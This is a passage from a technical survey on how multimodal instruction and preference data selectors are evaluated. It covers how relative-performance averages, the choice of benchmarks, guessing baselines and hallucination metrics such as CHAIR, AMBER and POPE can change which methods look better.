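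The random row for Vision-Flan in *OnceSelect* also seems to contain a copying error. Its POPE accuracy (85.0), POPE precision (90.7) and OCRBench score (27.8) are the same as those for a random subset of LLaVA-625K, a different pool. Without these three scores, random selection averages 97.3% instead of 98.8%.

For these reasons, a selector's score from one paper shouldn't be compared with a random baseline from another. The selector's margin over a random subset in the same paper is a safer measure, but it also depends on which tests the paper uses.

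### Whether beating full Vision-Flan means much

At a 15% budget, random subsets of Vision-Flan reach between 93.8% and 98.8% of full-data performance on average. On individual tests, they often beat the full dataset, and Sun and colleagues' scores for random subsets of different sizes suggest why.

| Test | Random 5% | Random 10% | Random 15% | Full pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoVQA | 20.0 | 18.1 | 16.3 | 15.5 |
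| OCRBench | 27.8 | 27.9 | 27.6 | 26.2 |
| MMBench (English) | 26.2 | 31.9 | 38.1 | 55.7 |

Training on more data makes the model much better at MMBench's multiple-choice questions and somewhat worse at InfoVQA's questions about infographics. Any selector can therefore beat full training on InfoVQA just by discarding data, but on MMBench even the best subset has to overcome a large loss from training on less data.

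CVS, the selector in that paper, reached 104.8% of full-data performance with 15% of Vision-Flan. Its largest gains over full training were on InfoVQA and DocVQA, where random subsets of every tested size also beat the full pool. Averaged over the other 11 scores, CVS reached 98.8% and random selection 92.0%. CVS's advantage over the full pool therefore depends on two tests where the full pool is a weak baseline, but it still beats random selection when those tests are excluded.

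The same caution applies to XMAS, whose 100.2% on Vision-Flan is only 1.8 points above a random subset. VisNec's 115.8% is 19 points above a random subset, which is too much to attribute to shorter training alone. But this result is unusually large, so repeated full-data runs would be valuable.

A selection method's lead over random selection can also shrink when the starting model is stronger. When Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL-2B on Vision-Flan, random subsets of 5% to 15% reached 97.8% to 98.6% of full-data performance, and CVS reached 99.7% to 100.1%.

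## Turning many benchmark scores into one figure

Most of the percentages in the previous sections are average relative performance, or ARP. ARP combines ten or more test scores into one number, which makes papers easier to read and selectors easier to rank. But the number depends on how the researchers average, which tests they include and how low the full-data scores are. In several papers, these factors determine whether a subset appears to beat the full pool.

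### How the average works

Let $s_m$ be the subset model's score on benchmark $m$, $F_m$ the full-data model's score, and $M$ the number of scores. Then

$$\text{ARP} = \frac{100}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{s_m}{F_m}$$

Many papers give only "subset performance divided by full-data performance", without specifying whether they divide before or after averaging across benchmarks. Dong, Pu and colleagues write out the calculation for OnceSelect, and they divide first. VisNec also divides first, as the scores in the paper show.

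Dividing before averaging gives every score in ARP the same weight, whatever its scale. Most benchmarks give a percentage, but MME scores run into the thousands, so in a plain average MME would count for more than all the other tests together.

### A worked example

*Data-DPO* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a selector for instruction data that borrows its loss function from DPO. The method measures how much one training step lowers the loss on each example in a sample of the pool, and trains a small model to predict which of two examples benefits more. It then builds the subset one example at a time, scoring candidates by the sum of this predicted preference, a quality rating from a vision-language model, and a diversity score that is higher for examples unlike those already chosen.

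The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5-7B with 10% of Vision-Flan. "DPO + Diversity" is a version without the quality rating. The percentages are relative to the full pool.

| Test | Full pool | Random | DPO + Diversity | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GQA | 47.30 | 43.31 | 45.22 (96%) | 46.06 (97%) |
| VizWiz | 55.88 | 56.02 | 55.20 (99%) | 56.38 (101%) |
| TextVQA | 35.83 | 36.13 | 38.01 (106%) | 38.62 (108%) |
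| ScienceQA | 61.43 | 60.92 | 62.32 (101%) | 59.89 (97%) |
| MME | 1270.40 | 1152.77 | 1189.84 (94%) | 1322.53 (104%) |
| MMBench (Chinese) | 50.26 | 39.61 | 39.00 (78%) | 43.47 (86%) |
| MMBench (English) | 55.67 | 31.88 | 47.94 (86%) | 49.14 (88%) |
| AI2D | 52.14 | 44.50 | 43.65 (84%) | 42.97 (82%) |
| ChartQA | 15.68 | 16.52 | 15.76 (101%) | 17.48 (111%) |
| DocVQA | 15.80 | 17.27 | 18.33 (116%) | 19.05 (121%) |
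| InfoVQA | 15.53 | 18.08 | 19.56 (126%) | 19.76 (127%) |
| MMStar | 35.32 | 34.36 | 35.29 (100%) | 36.30 (103%) |
| OCRBench | 26.20 | 27.90 | 27.50 (105%) | 28.10 (107%) |
| **ARP** | 100% | 95.30% | 99.26% | 102.63% |

The printed ARPs are correct, but averaging can cancel out large gains and losses on individual benchmarks. The model with an ARP of 99.26% scored more than a fifth lower than the full-data model on the Chinese MMBench and a quarter higher on InfoVQA.

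Without MME, the remaining 12 scores share a scale from 0 to 100. For DPO + Diversity, the mean of the 12 ratios of subset score to full-pool score is 99.7%. If we instead average the scores first, the subset's mean is 37.3 and the full pool's is 38.9, a ratio of 95.9%. The measured loss is therefore either almost zero or about 4%, depending on whether we average the ratios or the scores.

### Why the two averages differ

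The ratio of means can also be written as an average of ratios, with unequal weights:

$$\frac{\sum_m s_m}{\sum_m F_m} = \sum_m w_m\,\frac{s_m}{F_m}, \qquad w_m = \frac{F_m}{\sum_k F_k}$$

Each test's weight is proportional to its full-data score. The full-data model scores less than 16 on ChartQA, DocVQA and InfoVQA, so together they have 10% of the weight, compared with 25% in the mean of ratios.

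When the ratios are weighted equally, a one-point change affects the average more on some tests than on others. With 12 tests, one point on InfoVQA moves the mean of ratios by 0.54 percentage points, while one point on the Chinese MMBench moves it by only 0.17. The subset's 4.03-point gain on InfoVQA therefore adds 2.2 percentage points to the average, more than the 1.9 subtracted by its 11.26-point loss on the Chinese MMBench.

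Here are the results of several ways of averaging the same table.

| Average | Random | DPO + Diversity | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of 13 ratios (the paper's ARP) | 95.3% | 99.3% | 102.6% |
| Mean of 12 ratios, without MME | 95.7% | 99.7% | 102.5% |
| Geometric mean of the 12 ratios | 94.2% | 98.9% | 101.7% |
| Ratio of the 12 mean scores | 91.3% | 95.9% | 97.9% |

The full method scores higher than the full pool by the first three measures and lower by the fourth. Its lead over random selection hardly changes, at 6.8 points for the mean of 12 ratios and 6.6 for the ratio of means. Data-DPO's advantage over random selection is therefore much better supported than its advantage over training on the full pool.

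The choice of average can also change the order of methods with similar scores. Another version of the selector, which uses the quality rating and diversity but not the predicted preference, appears better than DPO + Diversity by ARP, at 100.2%. By the ratio of means, it is slightly worse, at 95.4% against 95.9%. Sun and colleagues don't report repeated runs for these versions, so either difference could be due to chance.

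Which average is better depends on the purpose. The mean of ratios treats a rise from 15 to 20 as equal to a rise from 45 to 60. This makes sense if each point on the harder test is three times as hard to gain, but not if the model can barely do the harder test. The ratio of means treats every point as equal, so it gives more weight to tests with high scores, and it needs all the tests to share a common scale. DCVLR, a data-curation challenge for visual reasoning, uses a third option and weights tests by their number of questions.

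The mean of ratios can also make each of two models look better than the other. Suppose model A scores 10 and 40 on two tests, and model B scores 20 on both. B's average relative to A is 125%, because the ratios are 2 and 0.5, but A's average relative to B is also 125%. The geometric mean, which multiplies the n ratios and takes the nth root, gives 100% in both directions. It still gives a low-scoring test as much weight as a high-scoring one.

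### Scores that guessing can reach

On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that guesses scores about 25%. If the full-data model scores 50 and the subset model scores 40, relative performance is 80%, which looks like a 20% loss. But the full-data model is only 25 points above guessing and the subset model is 15 points above it. The subset has lost 40% of what the model could do beyond guessing. With $c$ for the guessing score, the corrected ratio is

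$$\frac{s_m - c}{F_m - c} = \frac{40-25}{50-25} = 60\%$$

This has the same form as the share of the gain recovered, but uses the score from guessing instead of the untrained model's score. The untrained model's score is the better reference if available, because a model may already do better than guessing before training.

AI2D's questions have four options, so random guessing would score about 25%, and the correction for guessing applies. A model trained on the 10% of Vision-Flan that EL2N selects scores 29.92 on AI2D. That is 57% of the full-data model's score, but its lead over guessing is only 18% of the full-data model's lead.

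The correction for guessing is even larger for MME. Its perception part has ten categories, with two yes-or-no questions about each image. The score for a category is the percentage of questions answered correctly plus the percentage of images with both answers correct. Guessing gives about 50 plus 25 points per category, or 750 in total. In Sun and colleagues' experiments on CVS, the 10% subset of Vision-Flan scored 930.81 on MME, and the full pool scored 1270.40. If these are perception scores, as their size suggests, the subset has 73% of the full pool's score but only 35% of its margin over guessing. The subset's ARP is 103.5%.

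Subtracting 25 from MMBench scores to correct for guessing would be a mistake. MMBench asks each question several times with the options in a different order, and the model gets credit only if it is right every time, so guessing would score far below 25%. Some models trained on subsets of Vision-Flan also score below 25%. For example, the one trained on EL2N's 5% subset scores 18.90 on the English version. Because the guessing score is so low, correcting for it would barely change the 22% drop from 50.26 to 39.00 in the worked example.

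Correcting for chance can exaggerate small gains as well as reveal losses. MMStar consists of four-option questions that people checked to confirm they require the image. The full-data model scores 35.32, about 10 points above guessing. Data-DPO's gain of 0.98 points is 3% of that score but more than 9% of the lead over guessing. When a model scores this close to guessing, both ratios are unreliable, and a difference in points is easier to interpret.

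### When one weak score carries the average

A low full-data score is a problem even on tests where guessing is unlikely to help much. Sun and colleagues also trained Qwen2-VL-2B-Instruct on LLaVA-CoT, a dataset of about 99,000 questions with written-out reasoning. For this model, they left out four of their 12 benchmarks because scores were extremely poor even after full-data training. They kept MATH-Vision, which tests mathematics problems with figures, although the full-data model scores only 9.05 on it.

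With 5% of the data, Data-DPO scores 15.10 on MATH-Vision, which is 167% of the full pool's score. It scores below the full pool on all seven other tests, yet its ARP is 100.1%. Without MATH-Vision, its ARP is 90.6%, lower than a random subset's 92.4%. Data-DPO also falls behind random selection at the 10% and 15% budgets when MATH-Vision is excluded.

The gain on MATH-Vision may be real, since LLaVA-CoT is meant to teach reasoning. MME, at 71% of the full-data score, lowers the 5% subset's average. Excluding both tests cuts Data-DPO's lead over random selection from 5.8 points to 1.3. A reader interested in mathematics might still prefer the Data-DPO subset, but the MATH-Vision score is a better basis for that choice than the 100.1% average, which gives the false impression that the model kept its other abilities.

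The same problem occurs in a milder form with a larger model. With 10% of LLaVA-CoT, Data-DPO gave the 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 an ARP of 103.9%. The model scored 47.99 on We-Math, another mathematics test, with the subset, compared with 31.90 with the full pool. Without We-Math, the ARP falls to 99.7%, and Data-DPO's lead over random selection falls from 7.1 points to 2.4.

### Choosing the benchmarks

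In the Vision-Flan example, removing ChartQA, DocVQA and InfoVQA leaves nine scores on the 100-point scale.

| Mean of ratios, without MME | Random | DPO + Diversity | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the document and chart tests | 95.7% | 99.7% | 102.5% |
| Without them | 90.8% | 94.9% | 96.8% |

Removing the three tests turns a 2.5% gain over the full pool into a 3.2% loss. The random subset also beats the full pool on all three tests, by 10% on average. The lead over random selection again changes less and is 6.0 points without these tests.

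That lead also depends on the choice of tests. The model trained on the random subset scores only 31.88 on the English MMBench but 39.61 on the Chinese version. This is odd, because the full-data model does better in English. Perhaps the random-subset model often gives its English answers in a format that the scoring program doesn't accept. Leaving out the English version reduces Data-DPO's lead over random selection from 6.8 points to 4.6.

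Researchers also choose how many times to count a benchmark. Sun and colleagues count MMBench twice, once in each language. Averaging the two MMBench ratios first, so that the benchmark counts once, raises the ARP of DPO + Diversity from 99.3% to 100.7%. For OnceSelect, Dong, Pu and colleagues average nine scores from six benchmarks. MMBench, MME and POPE (a hallucination test) each appear twice, so they make up two thirds of the average. Two scores from the same benchmark tend to be correlated, so they provide less independent evidence than scores from two different benchmarks.

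Scores on some benchmarks barely change with the amount of training data. *MLLM-Selector* (2025) describes models trained on random samples of 10,000 to 665,000 examples. With more data, scores rose steadily on some benchmarks, levelled off on others, and rose unevenly on others. On the rest, scores showed little or no relation to the amount of data, so almost any subset would get a ratio near 100%. If half the benchmarks are like this and the subset loses 10% on the other half, ARP shows a loss of only 5%. Training on random subsets of a few sizes is a simple way to identify these benchmarks before comparing selectors.

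Different benchmarks can also favour different selectors. Wu, Mao and colleagues noticed a trade-off between MMBench and MME when they compared ScalSelect with other methods. The CVS experiments also show this trade-off. With 10% of Vision-Flan, CVS scores 54.3 on the English MMBench and 931 on MME, while SemDeDup scores 46.0 and 1236. An average can rank the two methods, but the better choice depends on what the model is for.

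A single test can move an average over ten tests from below 100% to above it. A model trained on the 15% of LLaVA-665K that VisNec selects scores higher than one trained on the full pool on four tests and lower on six, for an ARP of 100.2%. Its largest relative gain is on MM-Vet, a test of about 200 open-ended questions graded by GPT-4, where the score rises from 30.0 to 32.1. Without MM-Vet, the ARP is 99.4%, but VisNec's large lead over random selection hardly changes.

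### When the pool contains the test's training data

LLaVA-665K includes training questions from VQAv2 and GQA, as well as captions of images from the training set of TextVQA, which asks about text in photographs. The test questions are separate, but the full pool still trains the model on many images of the same kinds and, for VQAv2 and GQA, on the same style of question and answer. A random 15% of the pool contains about 15% of these examples.

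Results on these tests therefore partly measure how much of this practice a selector keeps. Dong, Cai and colleagues compare VisNec with 11 other ways of choosing 15% of LLaVA-665K, including random selection. None of the 12 subsets matches the full pool on VQAv2, GQA or TextVQA, but at least one beats it on each of the other seven tests.

| Mean of ratios, 15% of LLaVA-665K | Random | VisNec |
|---|---|---|
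| VQAv2, GQA and TextVQA | 92.1% | 97.4% |
| The other seven tests | 95.1% | 101.4% |
| All ten | 94.2% | 100.2% |

A paper with more tests of the first kind would report a lower ARP for the same model. VisNec beats random selection on both groups, by 5.3 and 6.2 points, so its advantage doesn't depend on the mix of tests.

A test's effect on the combined figure can reverse when the pool changes. The Cauldron includes training questions from DocVQA. When Sun and colleagues trained on random subsets of their sample from that pool, the DocVQA score rose from 20.6 with 10% of the sample to 27.5 with all of it. With Vision-Flan, the score fell from 17.3 with 10% of the pool to 15.8 with all of it. Training on the half of the Cauldron sample that CVS chose gave 90% of the full-data DocVQA score, while training on the tenth of Vision-Flan that CVS chose gave 134%. Much of that difference probably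 comes from the pools rather than from how well CVS selects.

Tests with related training data are still worth including, because a user may care about those tasks. Unrelated tests measure whether the model can apply what it learned to other kinds of tasks. Averaging the two groups separately shows how well the model does on each.

### What a results table should print

The individual scores matter most, because readers can calculate any average from them. The recalculations above are possible only because the Data-DPO, CVS and VisNec papers report theirs. Naharas and colleagues report only ARP in their main comparison of XMAS with other selectors, so readers can't tell which benchmarks account for its lead or check how the result changes when one is left out.

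A useful table of results has:

- the score on every test for the untrained model, the full pool, random subsets and the selected subset, with the spread over repeated runs;
- the guessing score, the highest possible score and the number of questions for each test;
- a mark for each test whose training questions or images are in the pool;
- the exact formula for the average, including how it treats two scores from one benchmark;
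- the lead over random selection, calculated with the same formula;
- the lowest and highest averages obtained by leaving out one test at a time.

Recomputing the average with one benchmark left out at a time takes only a few lines of code and no further training. For Data-DPO on Qwen2-VL-2B with 5% of LLaVA-CoT, the average falls from 100.1% to 90.6% without MATH-Vision and rises to 104.3% without MME.

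## Choosing tests for models trained on preferences

Most of the tests in the previous section have fixed answers, such as a letter, a number or a short phrase. They capture little of the effect of preference training, which mainly changes what a model writes in open-ended answers, such as which details of a photograph it mentions and whether it invents any. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA model to write answers that a reward model scores highly. Its score on LLaVA-Bench, which has open-ended questions, rose from 86.3 to 94.1. Its scores fell slightly on two tests with fixed answers, from 52.1 to 51.4 on MMBench and from 82.7 to 81.5 on POPE.

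Tests with fixed answers are still useful for detecting damage, such as the large drop on GQA after DPO in the DA-DPO experiments. But part of a drop may come from wording, if a model has learned to write "The cup is red" where the scoring program expects "red".

### Six common tests

| Test | Task | Size | Score | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Bench | Open questions about images | 60 questions | Judge's rating relative to a reference answer | Helpful, detailed answers |
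| MMHal-Bench | Open questions that tend to provoke false statements | 96 questions | Judge's rating from 0 to 6, and share of answers with a hallucination | Caution, including evasive answers |
| CHAIR | Describing an image | Often 500 images | Share of named objects, and of captions, that are wrong | Naming few objects |
| Object HalBench | Describing an image in detail | Probably 300 images | The same two shares | Naming few objects |
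| AMBER | Describing an image, and yes-or-no questions | 1,004 descriptions and 14,216 questions | False objects, coverage and F1 | Accurate and complete descriptions, if readers check coverage |
| POPE | "Is there a car in the image?" | 9,000 questions on COCO images | F1 | Recognizing common objects |

The size of LLaVA-Bench comes from Qiu and colleagues, but the ICONS paper lists 84 items. Qiu and colleagues don't give a size for Object HalBench, but all nine of its rates in their main results are multiples of a third of a percentage point, which is consistent with 300 images.

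On LLaVA-Bench, GPT-4 rates the model's answer and a reference answer written by a text-only version of GPT-4. The score is the model's rating as a percentage of the reference's.

MMHal-Bench covers eight types of question, including colours, counts, positions and objects that aren't there, for each of 12 topics. GPT-4 judges each response using a list of the objects in the image and an answer written by a person, without seeing the image itself. In one check on two models, Sun, Shen and colleagues found that the judge agreed with people in 94% of cases about whether an answer contained a hallucination. They designed the questions so that the original 13-billion-parameter LLaVA would get them wrong, so an equally capable model with different weaknesses would look better than LLaVA on this test.

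### Counting false objects

CHAIR needs no judge. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, defined two versions, one for objects and one for sentences:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}, \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{sentences with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all sentences}}$$

A program looks for mentions of 80 kinds of object from the COCO image collection, using a list of synonyms so that "player" counts as a person. An object counts as present if annotators outlined it in the image or mentioned it in a caption. Both sources are necessary because captions often leave objects out, and the outlines cover dining tables but not coffee tables, which people also call "tables".

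Captions in 2018 were usually one sentence long, but models now write whole paragraphs. Researchers now usually count captions instead of sentences. *Learning to Instruct for Visual Instruction Tuning* (2025) describes a typical setup, with 500 random COCO images and up to 512 tokens per description. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) gives the prompt as "Please help me describe the image in detail."

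This change makes $\text{CHAIR}_s$ depend heavily on length. If each object a model names has a 5% chance of being false, a caption with three objects has a 14% chance of containing an error, and one with 12 objects has a 46% chance. Changing the wording of the prompt can also lengthen captions and raise $\text{CHAIR}_s$. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) asked the original LLaVA for "a short caption" and then for "a brief description". The average length rose from 64 to 91, and $\text{CHAIR}_s$ rose from 32.7% to 62.7%. LLaVA also went from a lower $\text{CHAIR}_i$ than MultiModal-GPT with the first prompt (10.5% against 11.1%) to a higher one with the second (18.8% against 18.2%).

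CHAIR also misses every error that isn't a false object. If a caption gives the time on a tower clock as 4:00 when the clock reads 11:20, CHAIR checks only that there is a clock.

### Fewer errors or just fewer objects

Suppose a model describes 100 images with ten annotated objects each. Each caption names eight objects, and 40 of the captions include one false object. After preference training, the model writes the same captions but stops halfway through each one. The false objects are split evenly between the two halves. The last row shows a model that actually makes fewer errors.

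| Captions | Objects named | False objects | CHAIR$_i$ | CHAIR$_s$ | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 800 | 40 | 5% | 40% | 76% |
| Same captions, cut in half | 400 | 20 | 5% | 20% | 38% |
| Full length, fewer errors | 800 | 20 | 2.5% | 20% | 78% |

Coverage is the share of annotated objects that the captions mention. The last two models both have half the original $\text{CHAIR}_s$, but the model that stops halfway mentions only half as many real objects as before.

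$\text{CHAIR}_i$ distinguishes the two models here, but it won't always. *AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found that false objects tend to appear in the middle and later parts of a description. If 30 of the 40 false objects were in the second half, cutting the captions would also lower $\text{CHAIR}_i$ to 2.5%, and only coverage would reveal the problem. The paper also reports that when real descriptions were cut to different lengths, both coverage and hallucination tended to rise with length.

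AMBER therefore measures coverage directly. Let $R$ be the set of objects in a description, after removing words such as "picture" that don't name an annotated kind of object, and let $A$ be the objects that annotators found in the image. Then

$$\text{CHAIR} = 1 - \frac{|R\cap A|}{|R|}, \qquad \text{Cover} = \frac{|R\cap A|}{|A|}$$

Both are averages over the descriptions. Hal is the share of descriptions with at least one false object, so it corresponds to $\text{CHAIR}_s$. Cog is the share of named objects that annotators had listed as likely mistakes for that image. The annotations cover 337 kinds of object instead of 80. The word matching still makes errors, such as treating the "water" in "water bottle" as a separate object. AMBER's overall score averages F1 on the yes-or-no questions with one minus CHAIR and omits coverage, so it can reward short descriptions too.

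Published results for HA-DPO, a preference method, resemble the invented example. Qiu and colleagues list these results for reference but note that they are not directly comparable with their own runs.

| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Hal | CHAIR | Cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 36.4% | 7.8% | 51.0% |
| HA-DPO | 19.7% | 7.2% | 33.6% |

Hal fell by almost half, but the share of named objects that were false barely changed, and the model mentioned far fewer of the objects in the image. On Object HalBench, the share of descriptions with a false object fell from 54.7% to 39.9%, but the share of named objects that were false rose from 15.9% to 19.9%.

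The opposite can happen too. When Qiu and colleagues trained the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 with ordinary DPO, Hal rose from 33.9% to 45.7%, but coverage also rose, from 52.4% to 61.9%, and CHAIR fell from 7.1% to 6.6%. The descriptions named more objects, and a smaller share of those objects were hallucinated. Which model is better depends on the user. Rohrbach and colleagues cite a study in which some visually impaired people preferred complete captions and others preferred correct ones.

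Researchers who use COCO images can get the same check by reporting recall (the share of objects in the image that the caption mentions) alongside CHAIR, as *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) does.

### Yes-or-no questions

POPE avoids the length problem by asking about one object at a time. Half the questions are about objects in the image and half about absent ones. Li and colleagues choose the absent objects in three ways: at random, from the most common objects in the dataset, or from those that often appear alongside the objects in the image. Each way produces a version of the test with six questions on each of 500 images. *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025) describes a larger set of 27,000 questions that adds images from two other datasets.

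The usual score is F1, which combines precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) with recall (the share of present objects that get a "yes"). A model that always answers "yes" has 50% precision and 100% recall, for an F1 of 66.7%. The early model mPLUG-Owl got an F1 of 68.1% on the random version by answering "yes" 96% of the time, although only 53.3% of its answers were right. F1 therefore needs to be reported with the share of "yes" answers.

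The method of reading the answers also matters. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (2026) distinguishes several methods, including searching the generated text for "yes" or "no". It could not verify which method was used for any of the published baselines it surveyed.

POPE seems to be a poor test for choosing preference data. Qiu and colleagues used CLIP to rank their pool by difficulty, then trained one model on the hardest quarter and another on the easiest. The two models differed by more than 11 points on Object HalBench but scored 85.6 and 85.7 on POPE. Training on yes-or-no questions, the format POPE uses, can also raise the score. When Sun, Shen and colleagues added yes-or-no questions from VQAv2 to LLaVA's instruction data, the POPE score rose from 76.0 to 82.0.

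### Faults of judge scores

Judges tend to prefer long answers. In the same experiments, standard training with a 13-billion-parameter reward model raised the LLaVA-Bench score from 86.3 to 93.4 but left the MMHal-Bench score at 1.8. The researchers attribute this to longer answers that were no less prone to hallucination. They then gave the reward model extra facts about each image, such as human captions, and penalized length. The resulting model scored 94.1 on LLaVA-Bench and 2.1 on MMHal-Bench. Short or evasive answers can score well on MMHal-Bench, so the researchers recommend using both tests.

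A score above 100 on LLaVA-Bench means the judge rated the model's answers higher than the judge's own reference answers. Sun, Shen and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model scored 109.5 on complex questions, and SAE-V's best LLaVA-NeXT result is also above 100. A model can score this high and still make many errors, because the reference answers come from a model that wasn't given the image, and a longer answer with an invented detail can get a higher rating.

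Scores can also change when the judge does. Suppose a judge gives the reference 8 points and the model 7, for a score of 87.5. If a newer version of the judge gives the same answers 8 and 6, the score falls to 75. The untrained LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 90.03 on LLaVA-Bench in Ji and colleagues' experiments and 63.8 in Qiu and colleagues'. Differences in the judge, questions or scoring could explain this 26-point gap, which is larger than any gain from preference training in either paper. Researchers should save all answers and grade them again with one version of the judge before comparing models.

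The small number of questions adds sampling error. Suppose scores on single questions have a standard deviation of 25 points. With 60 questions, the standard error of the average is

$$\frac{25}{\sqrt{60}} \approx 3.2$$

so the 95% margin is about 6.3 points either way. For two models that answer the same questions, the relevant spread is that of the differences between their scores. If this is also 25 points, a gap of less than about 6 points could be due to the choice of questions.

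Grading the same answers repeatedly barely narrows the margin. If the judge's inconsistency has a standard deviation of 10 points and accounts for part of the 25, removing it completely would lower the margin only to 5.8 points. Narrowing the margin to 2 points would take about 600 questions.

Many reported gains are smaller than this. Sun, Shen and colleagues also used their reward model as a filter for LLaVA's instruction data. Removing 30%, 50% and 70% of the examples gave LLaVA-Bench scores of 81.8, 81.5 and 81.2, compared with 81.0 for the unfiltered data. These differences are too small to show that the filter helped.

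### When the filter also grades the result

If the same reward model picks the training pairs and grades the trained model, part of the measured gain comes from the reward model's own biases. Suppose a reward model overrates bright colours. It gives larger margins to pairs in which the chosen image is brighter, so a filter that keeps large-margin pairs selects more of them, and the image generator learns to use brighter colours. The reward model then gives the new images higher scores, even if people like them no better.

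For example, Yang and colleagues tested FiFA on image generators with both Pick-a-Pic and a second pool, the 645,000 pairs of the HPSv2 dataset. FiFA computed margins for the second pool with the HPSv2 reward model, so PickScore is the more independent grader there. The table shows the scores of SDXL, the larger generator, on the Pick-a-Pic test prompts.

| Training data | HPSv2 (also the filter) | PickScore (independent) |
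|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.85 | 22.28 |
| Full pool | 26.98 | 22.32 |
| 5,000 pairs from FiFA | 27.26 | 22.24 |

Training on the subset raised the model's HPSv2 score about three times as much as training on the full pool, but left its PickScore slightly lower than before training. The researchers tested two generators on three sets of prompts, and in all six cases the subset beat the full pool on HPSv2 and scored slightly lower on PickScore. A third metric, which rates only how attractive an image is, was higher for the subset in all six. The HPSv2 gain could therefore reflect a real improvement in appearance that does not raise PickScore.

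Human ratings can help settle such a disagreement. In the human comparison reported earlier, FiFA won 60% of the judgments that favoured one side. With 400 prompts and no real difference, that share would rarely exceed 55% by chance. However, these ratings seem to be for models trained on Pick-a-Pic, where the independent grader also favoured FiFA. They therefore don't resolve the disagreement on the HPSv2 pool.

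People can prefer long answers too, so it helps to ask them about accuracy and helpfulness separately. When Sun, Shen and colleagues collected preference data, they first asked annotators which answer had fewer hallucinations, and asked which was more helpful only if the answers tied. The same two questions, in the same order, would work for evaluation, provided the raters don't know which model wrote which answer.

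### Two datasets that change places

The choice of test can determine which preference data looks better. The table gives fuller results for Qiu and colleagues' ordinary DPO runs on their two smaller pools, VLFeedback and LLaVA-RLHF.

| Test | Untrained | VLFeedback | LLaVA-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench, descriptions with a false object (lower is better) | 54.7% | 49.0% | 58.3% |
| AMBER, coverage | 51.0% | 55.1% | 50.8% |
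| AMBER, F1 on yes-or-no questions | 74.7 | 84.6 | 86.6 |
| MMHal-Bench, rating | 2.19 | 2.19 | 2.10 |
| MMHal-Bench, hallucination rate (lower is better) | 57% | 65% | 57% |
| LLaVA-Bench | 63.8 | 72.1 | 68.7 |
| GQA | 62.0 | 59.8 | 60.7 |
| SeedBench | 66.1 | 63.5 | 64.5 |

VLFeedback is better on descriptions and LLaVA-Bench, while LLaVA-RLHF is better on yes-or-no questions and preserves slightly more general ability. On MMHal-Bench, VLFeedback has a higher average rating, but LLaVA-RLHF has a lower hallucination rate.

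The 8-point difference in hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench, which has 96 questions, and the 3.4-point difference on LLaVA-Bench are too small to interpret because both are well within sampling error. The LLaVA-Bench result may also be partly circular, because GPT-4V rated the VLFeedback pairs and the closely related GPT-4 graded the answers. The 9.3-point gap on Object HalBench is slightly larger than the margin of error, which is about 8 points for two sets of 300 descriptions. The 2-point gap on AMBER's 14,216 questions is also probably too large to be sampling error. The reversal between these two tests is therefore the most credible result, though each dataset had only one training run.

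### A small set of tests

Four checks cover the main risks without many overlapping scores.

| What to check | Test | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | AMBER's 1,004 descriptions | CHAIR and Hal |
| Coverage | The same descriptions | Cover and average length |
| Helpfulness | Blind comparisons on several hundred open questions | Wins, ties and average length |
| Retained ability | GQA and SeedBench | Change from the untrained model |

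Human raters should judge helpfulness in at least a sample of the comparisons. A model can judge the rest if it was not used to rate or filter the training pairs. LLaVA-Bench can supply some of the questions but is too small to use alone. AMBER's yes-or-no questions are a useful addition when colours, counts or actions matter, because its description scores cover only objects.

The limits are best set before training. For example, a team might accept a filtered subset only if Hal is at least 5 points lower than with a random subset of the same size, coverage is no more than 2 points lower, and GQA stays within a point of the untrained model. At a Hal of about 36%, the margin of error for comparing two models on 1,004 images is roughly 4 points, so a subset would often meet a smaller required improvement by chance.

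## Studies that fix the recipe and vary only the data

Papers on selectors are hard to compare because each group chooses its own recipe and tests. A few recent studies fix the model, the training settings and the evaluation, so only the training data differs between runs. Their training sets range from 1,000 examples to 200 billion tokens. The largest go beyond alignment data because the model must first learn to connect images with text.

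### DCVLR: 1,000 examples for visual reasoning

In the DCVLR challenge at NeurIPS 2025, each team supplied a training set for visual reasoning. The organizers fixed the optimizer, the learning-rate schedule, the length of training, the ten tests and the starting model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, which could already follow instructions.

One team entered 1,000 examples in the challenge and raised the overall score from 38.4% to 46.0%. Most of the examples came from Walton Multimodal Cold Start, a dataset the organizers provided. The team picked Walton because its examples lie close, in the model's feature space, to those of LiveXivTQA. LiveXivTQA tests models on the contents of scientific papers and makes up almost half of the challenge's questions. *Data-Efficient Curation for Multimodal Reasoning under Fixed Training Protocols* (Shin, Buriek and colleagues, 2026) reports controlled experiments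 that were run after the challenge to explain this gain.

The researchers measured difficulty by having the starting model answer each Walton question 16 times, with some randomness, and counting the correct answers, $k$. A low $k$ means a hard example. This measure is rough, since a question the model gets right 60% of the time still has a 28% chance of a $k$ of 8 or less. But the filter only needs to separate broad groups, and a preliminary check with eight attempts gave similar results.

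| Training data | Runs | Overall score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | – | 38.4% | – |
| 1,000 random examples from Walton | 5 | 47.5% | 1.0 |
| 1,000 with $k \ge 15$ (easy) | 3 | 44.0% | 2.4 |
| 1,000 with $k \le 8$ | 3 | 49.1% | 0.2 |
| 1,000 with $k \le 3$ (hardest) | 3 | 47.2% | 2.3 |

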